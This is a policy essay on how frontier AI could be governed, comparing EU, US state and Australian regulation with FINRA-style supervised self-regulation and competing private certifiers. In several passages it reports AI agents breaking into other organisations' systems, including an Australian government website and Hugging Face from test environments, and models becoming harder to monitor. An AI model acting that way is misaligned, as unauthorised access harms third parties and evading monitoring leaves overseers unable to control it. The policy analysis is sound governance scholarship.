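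The counter-argument is that small groups of experts act faster, as Fort's ratings suggested, and delay is dangerous when models improve within months. Browser makers also set standards without the consent of website owners, but they can do so only because they control access to users.

However, small groups do not always write demanding rules. The Dumfries House Principles took about 11 weeks and contain little that an auditor could check. The EU's process was far more open and took longer, but its code requires specific tests and reports.

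Accepting other regulators' judgments too readily can also be dangerous, as it was when foreign regulators relied on American certification of the 737 MAX. If every government accepted one AI testing body's verdict without question, an error by that body could spread worldwide.

A small expert group is probably the best choice for writing a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, provided that others can rerun the test and publish their results. The case for wider participation is much stronger in deciding how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Experts can estimate that risk, but being good at testing models doesn't give them the right to accept it for everyone else.

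## What can a central regulator do that standards bodies cannot?

A public regulator can demand information from a developer, bind companies that would never volunteer to comply, stop a release and punish a breach. A standards body can do none of this unless a law or a gatekeeper backs it. The EU has held all four powers over frontier AI since August 2026, and some American states hold a few of them. But these laws mostly don't define what counts as safe, so regulators mainly enforce norms written by developers or by groups that included them.

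### What legal force adds

Without a legal right of access, outside testers depend on a developer's goodwill. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic could have decided otherwise in each case.

Laws also bind companies that stay out of voluntary schemes. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU. This matters most when one company outside the scheme can cause the harm that the others are working to prevent.

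The strongest argument for a regulator is that it can make rivals take the same precautions, so that a careful developer doesn't fall behind. In the earlier worked example, the fear of losing ground to a faster rival raised the share of breaches that outsiders had to catch from 20% to 70%. If every rival has to take the same precaution, that share falls back to 20%. An industry agreement could have the same effect, but only if each member trusted the others to comply. The regulator's advantage shrinks if a strong rival operates outside its territory.

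### From a 2023 paper to a regulator modelled on aviation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early and detailed version of the case, with three reasons why frontier models might need their own rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people misusing a released model, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim.

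"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. It proposed a process for writing safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards. An authority could punish breaches, or developers could need a licence to release a model or even to train one. The paper favoured writing the standards through multistakeholder processes that could revise them quickly, rather than leaving the regulator to write them alone. It also warned against overregulation, and did not consider any model released by then to have the dangerous abilities it described.

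The EU and several American states have since adopted forms of reporting and enforcement, but not licensing. In June 2026 a leading developer proposed something close to licensing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator like the FAA, the American aviation authority. Models above a computing-power threshold would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

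Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, hoping the disclosures would show lawmakers what to regulate. He thought that by mid-2026 the risks were clear enough for binding rules, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks.

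OpenAI had published a weaker proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal's evaluator could not block a release, and policymakers would still have to build much of the system, including the thresholds and the institutions that assess models.

Anthropic has an interest in its proposal, which would bind its rivals and require tests that a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports critics' fear that such rules would entrench the biggest companies. But a power to block releases would also constrain Anthropic, and self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. The comparison with aviation is a bigger weakness, because an AI regulator would lack the FAA's long experience, and even the FAA was vulnerable to deception over the 737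 MAX.

### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office increase pressure on a developer in stages, for example if the office suspects that the developer tests its most capable model in an environment the model could escape from.

Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information, such as the company's security procedures and test records. If these are not enough, or if the office's scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

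The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the measures that can follow. The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may first open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

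The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. An implementing regulation has governed evaluations and fine proceedings since 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its provisions, which include a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. These protections make decisions fairer and easier to defend in court, but also slower.

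The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the office finished asking questions about it. In this respect the office is weaker than the regulator Amodei proposed. A recall also can't retrieve weights that the developer has already published.

### What the AI Office has done with them

In August, the EU sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered safety, security and training, and Mätzler reports that providers of the most capable models received extra questions. No industry scheme has questioned so many frontier and near-frontier developers at once, and a company that ignores the questions risks a fine.

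The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Both companies had replied by 4 December, and the Commission was assessing their answers, according to *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

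The Commission has not announced a fine or an order to correct a model, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million about two years after opening the case. At that pace, an AI Office case opened in early 2027 would end in 2029, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

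The office may also lack authority over the incidents that caused the most alarm. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Commission could reply that breaking into another company's systems goes beyond testing. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers don't cover a developer's most capable, and possibly most dangerous, models while it uses them only in-house.

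Several proposals would strengthen the office. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored in tests.

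### California trusts first and verifies later

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also bars developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires anonymous channels for such reports. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

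SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose information that the state can check and use to write better laws later.

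Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but find California's ability to check developers underdeveloped. They say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, and must make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state is still working out important details, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritise.

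Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for not requiring a company to act when it finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released. Inaction breaks the law only if the company's own framework promised action.

The fines are also small compared with the value of releasing a model. If a regulator caught one breach in five, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face an expected fine of up to €120 million under the AI Act, but only $200,000 for a single violation in California. SB 53 can probably get a company to file a report, but its fines won't get the company to delay a valuable model.

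### Audit duties in Illinois and New York's version

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois added the strongest check with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

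An annual legal duty is firmer than the audit pledge in the White House accord, because a company can't drop the duty when it becomes inconvenient. But an audit's value depends on the standard it applies and the auditor's independence. The Transparency Coalition, which helped word the Illinois bill, says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is NIST's voluntary one. State lawmakers are using it as a baseline, although it contains little on dangerous frontier capabilities.

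Other states are trying to define a competent auditor. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditing organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. A register can keep out unqualified firms, but it won't stop an honest firm from worrying about losing its client. Random assignment and central payment addressed that problem in Gujarat.

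### Australia reacts to a break-in

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and for its slow response. Ministers said the effect on their systems was minor but called the delay unacceptable.

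On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a safety regulator for all frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. According to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the rules would cover security throughout development, management of serious risks and rapid reporting of incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that companies would also need to publish safety frameworks and have their models independently evaluated. The government promised significant penalties but had not set them.

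The episode is good evidence for mandatory reporting. OpenAI could have followed the voluntary norm of prompt disclosure, but the victim still waited about three months. The EU's code would have allowed five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The evidence for a separate Australian regulator is weaker. Australia is a small market that a developer could leave at modest cost, and its government may have little influence over companies' decisions in California. Its best option is to adopt requirements close to those of the EU and the American states, so that developers have little to gain by leaving.

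### Washington stops releases without a rule

A government can also restrict AI models without a central regulator, as the US did in the summer of 2026. On 12 June Anthropic said it had suspended two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce ordered it, on national security grounds, to restrict access by foreign nationals (China Daily, 2026). Anthropic said it could not reliably apply that restriction, so it shut off the models for everyone. Two weeks later, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported a similar limit on OpenAI's newest model. Axios describes the government's moves over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as improvised regulation driven by fears about cyberattacks.

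The American government stopped two leading developers within a month, which no standards body or industry group has ever done. It did so while publicly opposing anything like a licensing agency for AI. An executive order that June had given the government a somewhat larger role, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step.

But the restrictions were based on who could use a model, and the government had no settled safety standard to apply. Developers therefore couldn't know in advance which test to pass or whether the government would treat them all the same way. Outsiders had no basis for judging whether the decision was about safety, trade or politics. European users lost access too, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was "not a security risk". Amodei's proposal would guard against these problems by limiting the blocking power to four named dangers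 and adding protection against political favouritism.

### Would a regulator know enough and act in time?

Governments struggle to find people who can judge a frontier model. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission was hiring more by August, but the non-profit Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will take at least 160 people by 2030.

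The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, which held a special meeting in October about models escaping control. Its members include Anderljung, Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting of the code of practice. The panel is impressive, but its membership shows how small the field is. People also move between oversight work and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's 2025 report and worked on the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works for the state agency that receives California's incident reports.

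Rules also take a long time to make. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2026. Amodei, who wants more regulation, thinks governments' current measures are at least a year behind the technology. The delay is worst when lawmakers put technical details into the statute. California tried to reduce this delay by having a state agency recommend updates to key definitions, but the legislature still has to pass them.

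Computing thresholds are the clearest example of a detail that goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, training that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ and fall below both. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2023 and suggested starting with computing power and refining the definition later. A threshold is still useful for deciding which developers to question first, provided that the regulator can also regulate dangerous models that fall below it.

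Elections can also undo public rules, as happened with President Biden's AI order, and a future Congress could override the state laws. But the developers' pledges to pause were no more durable, and repealing a statute at least takes a public vote.

### Who wrote the rules that regulators enforce?

The table shows how public authorities and developers divide the work under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the authority can compel | Who decides what counts as safe |
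|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, access, corrections, withdrawal | Independent chairs wrote the code after consulting industry and others, and each signatory sets its own acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, compliance with it, incident reports | Each developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, incident reports | Mostly each developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published framework, incident reports, yearly audits | Each developer, with auditors checking |
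| Australia's plan | Security controls, evaluations, frameworks, incident notice | Not yet settled |
| American restrictions of summer 2026 | Limits on who could use a model | The government, without a published standard |

So the laws have done more to make safety frameworks visible and attach consequences to breaking them than to improve their content. Legally requiring a developer to follow its framework makes the framework more credible but doesn't change the promises in it.

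Legally enforcing a company's own safety commitments can even lead it to weaken them. Suppose one developer promises to run every dangerous-capability test at least 50 times and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first runs a test 40 times, it has broken the law. The second could run it five times and argue that it has complied, which gives the first a reason to make its own promise vaguer. Regulators can counter this by requiring detailed commitments, which is why Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of California's most important choices.

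Martino Lena describes a similar problem in Europe, where the code specifies when a company must disclose something but largely leaves the company to decide what is relevant. Unlike California, the EU does not have to accept the company's decision. If an evaluation under Article 92 raises serious concern, the Commission can order a developer to reduce the risk even if the developer has fully followed its own framework. To use that power, the AI Office would have to defend its own judgement of what is too dangerous, and it has a few dozen safety specialists, while the companies know their models far better.

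## Would supervised self-regulation combine the two?

Developers know their models better than any regulator does, but only a public authority can compel them to act. Supervised self-regulation tries to combine that knowledge and authority by putting an industry's self-regulatory organisation under a public agency that can approve, change or overrule its rules. American stockbrokers have been regulated this way since the 1930s. Their record suggests that it could work for frontier AI if a law made membership compulsory and the agency was willing to step in. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no such law or agency.

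### How FINRA governs stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Mark Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a company that dislikes the rules of one stock exchange can list its shares on another, but brokerage firms can't choose their regulator because they all have to join FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

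According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A rewritten rule goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules itself.

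If a broker cheats a customer, FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay the money and bar the broker from the industry for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC did not always have this much control. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress gave the SEC much more power over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps had become apparent in how they did their job.

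### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer might buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20⅛, and the difference, called the spread, was income for the dealer and a cost to investors.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar, such as ⅛ or ⅜, which almost always kept the spread between buying and selling prices at a quarter or more. With a quarter-dollar spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York Stock Exchange routinely used odd eighths.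 Christie and Schultz suspected that the Nasdaq dealers were colluding, at least tacitly. When newspapers reported the findings that May, dealers in several large stocks, including Microsoft, began to quote odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by almost half within a day or so.

The SEC published its own report in August 1996. It found that dealers had harassed colleagues who undercut them, and that the NASD had seen signs of the problem for years without acting. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 its regulatory arm merged with that of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

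The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than 50 years but did not stop the practice. Two academics were able to expose it because anyone could obtain the price quotes. Nobody outside an AI company has equivalent data on how it tests its models, so an AI standards body captured by industry might go unnoticed for longer. But once the scandal was public, the SEC had the power to force reforms that the dealers would probably not have chosen.

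FINRA's later record is mixed. It examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without finding his fraud, although the SEC also missed it despite repeated warnings. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that a former FINRA enforcement chief thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 deserved the label.

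### What Hassabis proposed

Much of the interest in an AI version comes from an essay by the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. It describes the following steps:

1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry pays most of the cost, and the board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
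2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and keeps them up to date. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", whichever country it comes from.
3. Developers voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body and federal agencies test them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
4. At first the body designs its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.
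5. Once the process works well, a frontier model has to pass it before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
6. If the danger grows, the body can tighten the rules and even coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio said it needed a clear route from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one, and the lack of one is a serious gap. Hassabis gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved reliable. Developers could argue for years that the tests weren't ready, and since the science of testing is immature, they would often be right. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model two days before release.

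Hassabis encourages frontier developers to have strong internal security, but the required test applies only when a developer releases a model. It would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July 2026.

### From federal oversight to a private authority

A few days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would have given a larger part in setting the standards to AI companies and to Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks. Bloomberg said it was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

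The plan was partly a response to the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer, which both companies thought excessive. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the idea of a federally supervised body stalled, according to Stan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

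In September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

One of the authority's planned jobs is to certify outside auditors, but under the White House accord, companies are expected to hire their auditors by 31 December. The first auditors will therefore probably start work before anyone has certified them.

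### What is lost without a supervisor

The table applies the four tests of a credible norm to two versions of the idea.

| Test | Compulsory body with a public supervisor | Standards Authority as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Members may write weak rules, but the supervisor can rewrite them | May be good, since the same experts would write it, but no public agency can correct it |
| Compliance | Rivals have to follow the same rules, so careful developers lose less ground | A developer can stay out, or leave when a rule becomes expensive |
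| Visibility | Examiners can have a legal right to records | Examiners see what members agree to show them |
| Consequences | Fines, a blocked release or exclusion from the market | Criticism and loss of membership |

The planned Standards Authority fails most clearly on enforcement. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law bars non-members from the business, but a developer could leave the Standards Authority and still release new models.

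In the earlier example of a race, complying with a norm cost a developer 300, including the ground it lost to rivals, and brought it a private benefit of 20. If an inspector catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 560 to deter them. Expulsion from a voluntary club might cost a developer only 100 in reputation. A supervisor could easily impose a penalty above 560 by blocking the release of a valuable model, and by binding rivals it would also bring the cost of complying back down towards 100.

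Companies could face consequences for breaking the authority's rules even without a formal supervisor. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has no such supervisor, but a federal regulator can close its members' plants. Large customers or governments could refuse to buy AI models that lack the authority's approval, and the EU's AI Office could treat a breach of the authority's rules as a reason to investigate. So far, no large customer, government or the AI Office has promised to do so.

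Removing the government also creates a legal problem, because competitors who jointly agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. Rival stockbrokers can agree on standards of conduct because Congress gave their self-regulation a basis in statute. The Standards Authority would lack that protection, so the slowdown Hassabis had in mind would be the hardest thing for it to organise.

### Thomas's design

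Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, three months before Hassabis, and published a detailed design at the end of July. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The supervisor would control this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. It could also add companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid the rules. Thomas would not let members set the boundary because they would gain by drawing it in their own favour.

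Members would elect the industry governors. In April Thomas wanted to give every company its own seat. He now thinks this would make the board too large, and that elections make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

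The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the result was inadequate. The American energy regulator, by contrast, can't write NERC's standards for the electricity grid. Thomas argues that without this threat, an industry body would write one acceptable set of rules and stop. Developers would rather draft a rule themselves than have the government do it, so the threat should keep them writing rules.

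Thomas would also require models used only in-house to pass safety tests. The body's examiners would audit a model's whole life, from data selection to monitoring after release. If a developer disputed their findings, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal cases would be rare and could be appealed to the board, then the supervisor and finally a federal court. The supervisor could also act directly against a developer, in case the body was too lenient.

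The government would fund this by charging companies that supply computing power, within upper and lower limits set by law. Staff could then earn around $1 million a year, roughly what good AI engineers cost. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would pay much of the levy, and all three develop AI or own stakes in companies that do. This conflict of interest matters less than it would for a body funded by voluntary contributions, because companies can't withhold a levy that the law requires.

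The weakest part of the design is how independent governors would be chosen. A candidate would need majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. With ten industry governors, five could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but in Gujarat the factories' power to choose their auditors was a large part of the problem. Letting industry governors comment on candidates but not veto them would be safer.

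The choice of supervisor is also difficult. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators but can't judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Thomas proposes building a new supervisor within the Commerce Department from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. But the center is currently unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

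### Five questions the proposals left open

In July, Nguyen and colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution listed five problems that any American self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA would have to solve.

| Problem | Why it is hard | Their remedy | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Industry money can influence the rules, and public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time | Pay for writing safety specifications entirely with non-industry money | A majority of independent governors and a compulsory levy |
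| National security | Tests can reveal secrets, and a body with access to every unreleased model would be a prime target for spies | Agree in advance on what to publish, what to tell the developer and what to classify | Keep foreign companies out, since their staff can't get security clearance |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups | Countries eventually recognise one another's approvals |
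| Access and talent | Developers currently decide what testers see, and most experts work for companies | Tie companies' funding to access, and make testing a career | Legal powers to examine, and high pay |
| Measurement | Benchmarks go out of date, and models change after tests | Certify a developer's processes and monitoring instead of one test result | Staff keep updating the tests |

Nguyen and colleagues think that changing who sits on the board can't solve the problem of independence. They would split the work into three separately funded parts. Neutral funders would pay for defining a safe model, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as the RAND Corporation would run the tests. This addresses a weakness in FINRA, which uses money from the firms it regulates to write the rules, look for breaches and punish them. Their system would also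 be harder to coordinate, and they don't identify the neutral funders.

Their answer on measurement also has a drawback. Responsible Care's auditors certified processes too, with no measurable effect on emissions. A body that certified only how a developer tests its models might approve a careful process that still led to the release of a dangerous model. It would need some way to reject a bad result, even if it had only provisional confidence in that result.

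### Should certifiers compete?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies rather than one. Each body would write its own standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose any body or none. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if its model escaped from a test and caused damage.

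Ball expects competition to keep compliance costs low and to encourage better methods, such as automated tests. Specialised bodies could also serve open-source developers, whose models need different safeguards. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of any body that carelessly overlooks breaches, and every developer it certified would lose its legal shield at once.

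Credit ratings are the closest test of the idea, because companies that sell bonds choose and pay the agencies that grade them. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. From the late 1990s a smaller agency, Fitch, grew from about a tenth of the market to about a third. In 2011 Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. Where Fitch's share rose more, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and their grades became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

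That finding is disputed. In 2015 Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argued that the industries where Fitch grew differed in other ways, and after allowing for this they found no evidence that competition inflated grades. Competition can even help when investors pay the new agency. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, started rating it too. In Ball's plan developers would choose their own regulator, so the evidence that competition inflates grades is more relevant.

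In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model of forum shopping, a developer picks the most lenient certifier that buyers will still trust. Suppose buyers think a new AI model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buy only if certified models average at least 70. A certifier that passes every model above 40 is strict enough, because scores from 40 to 100 average 70. One that passed only models above 60 would certify safer models on average, but no developer would take the extra risk of failing. If a developer's reputation is so good that buyers expect a score evenly spread between 60 and 100, they expect an average of 80 without any test, so the developer can choose a certifier that passes everything.

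In the model, trusted developers therefore face the weakest checks. That is a poor result for frontier AI because the best-known companies also build the most capable models. Buyers also set the standard according to the risks they face, which hardly include a biological attack on other people.

Ball's collective penalty is meant to stop this, but it may be too weak. If a lenient body saves a developer 100 a year and the legal shield is worth 1,000, the developer gains by choosing that body unless the yearly chance of revocation is at least 10%. Major accidents are probably rarer than that, so the commission would have to find lenient bodies through its own inspections. It might also hesitate to punish a body that had certified several leading developers, just as browser makers moved slowly against Symantec. Thomas adds that the penalty depends on members putting pressure on one another,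 which works badly in the small, specialised bodies that Ball also wants.

### Can a private body use public power?

American law limits how far Congress can hand its power to private organisations. Courts generally accept private help if a public agency keeps the final say. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures, because the company is subordinate to a federal agency. Congress can also repair a design that fails. After an appeals court ruled in 2022 that horse racing's new private regulator was too independent, Congress let the Federal Trade Commission change the regulator's rules.

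Punishment is harder to delegate than rule-writing. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI body that blocked a model worth billions would face the same challenge.

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in court. Under the US Constitution, people who exercise serious executive power must be properly appointed, usually by the president with the Senate's approval, and FINRA's officials are not. Thomas thinks a board the president can't dismiss is one of the model's best features, now that the president can dismiss the heads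 of independent agencies at will, but Morgan sees that independence as the defect. Only the courts can settle this, and until they do, a developer that disliked one of the AI body's rulings could challenge the body's right to exist.

The Cato Institute would leave testing and standards to private bodies, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a release. Several specialised bodies would each answer to an agency that knows the field, such as the health department for biological risks. Unlike Ball's certifiers, most of these bodies would do different jobs, so a developer of a general-purpose model couldn't avoid the biology tests by choosing the cybersecurity body. A single federal office would set the minimum standard for all of them.

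Agency review would slow decisions, and the Cato Institute acknowledges that tighter government control reduces the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. But most decisions don't need full review. FINRA's minor rules take effect immediately, and an AI body could update its tests the same way. A few weeks of review is acceptable for a decision to block a release, provided the model stays unreleased in the meantime.

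### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Self-regulators have protected their members' income before. New York Stock Exchange members charged investors fixed minimum commissions until 1975, when the SEC abolished them and rates for large investors fell sharply. The SEC had supervised the exchange for about 40 years by then. This and the Nasdaq scandal support the Cohere chief executive's fear that a safety body could become a cartel.

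Thomas replies that the risk is smaller in AI than among stockbrokers. A small brokerage can struggle with the cost of paperwork, but a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of safety tests would deter few newcomers. Hassabis's version would also exempt any model below the frontier thresholds, including those from most start-ups and universities.

This answers the objection about cost, but a rule can favour some developers without being expensive. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic little, since they sell access to their best models and keep the weights private, but it would badly damage a company whose business depends on publishing weights. The ban might still be justified, because nobody can recall published weights, but companies that compete with open models should not decide that.

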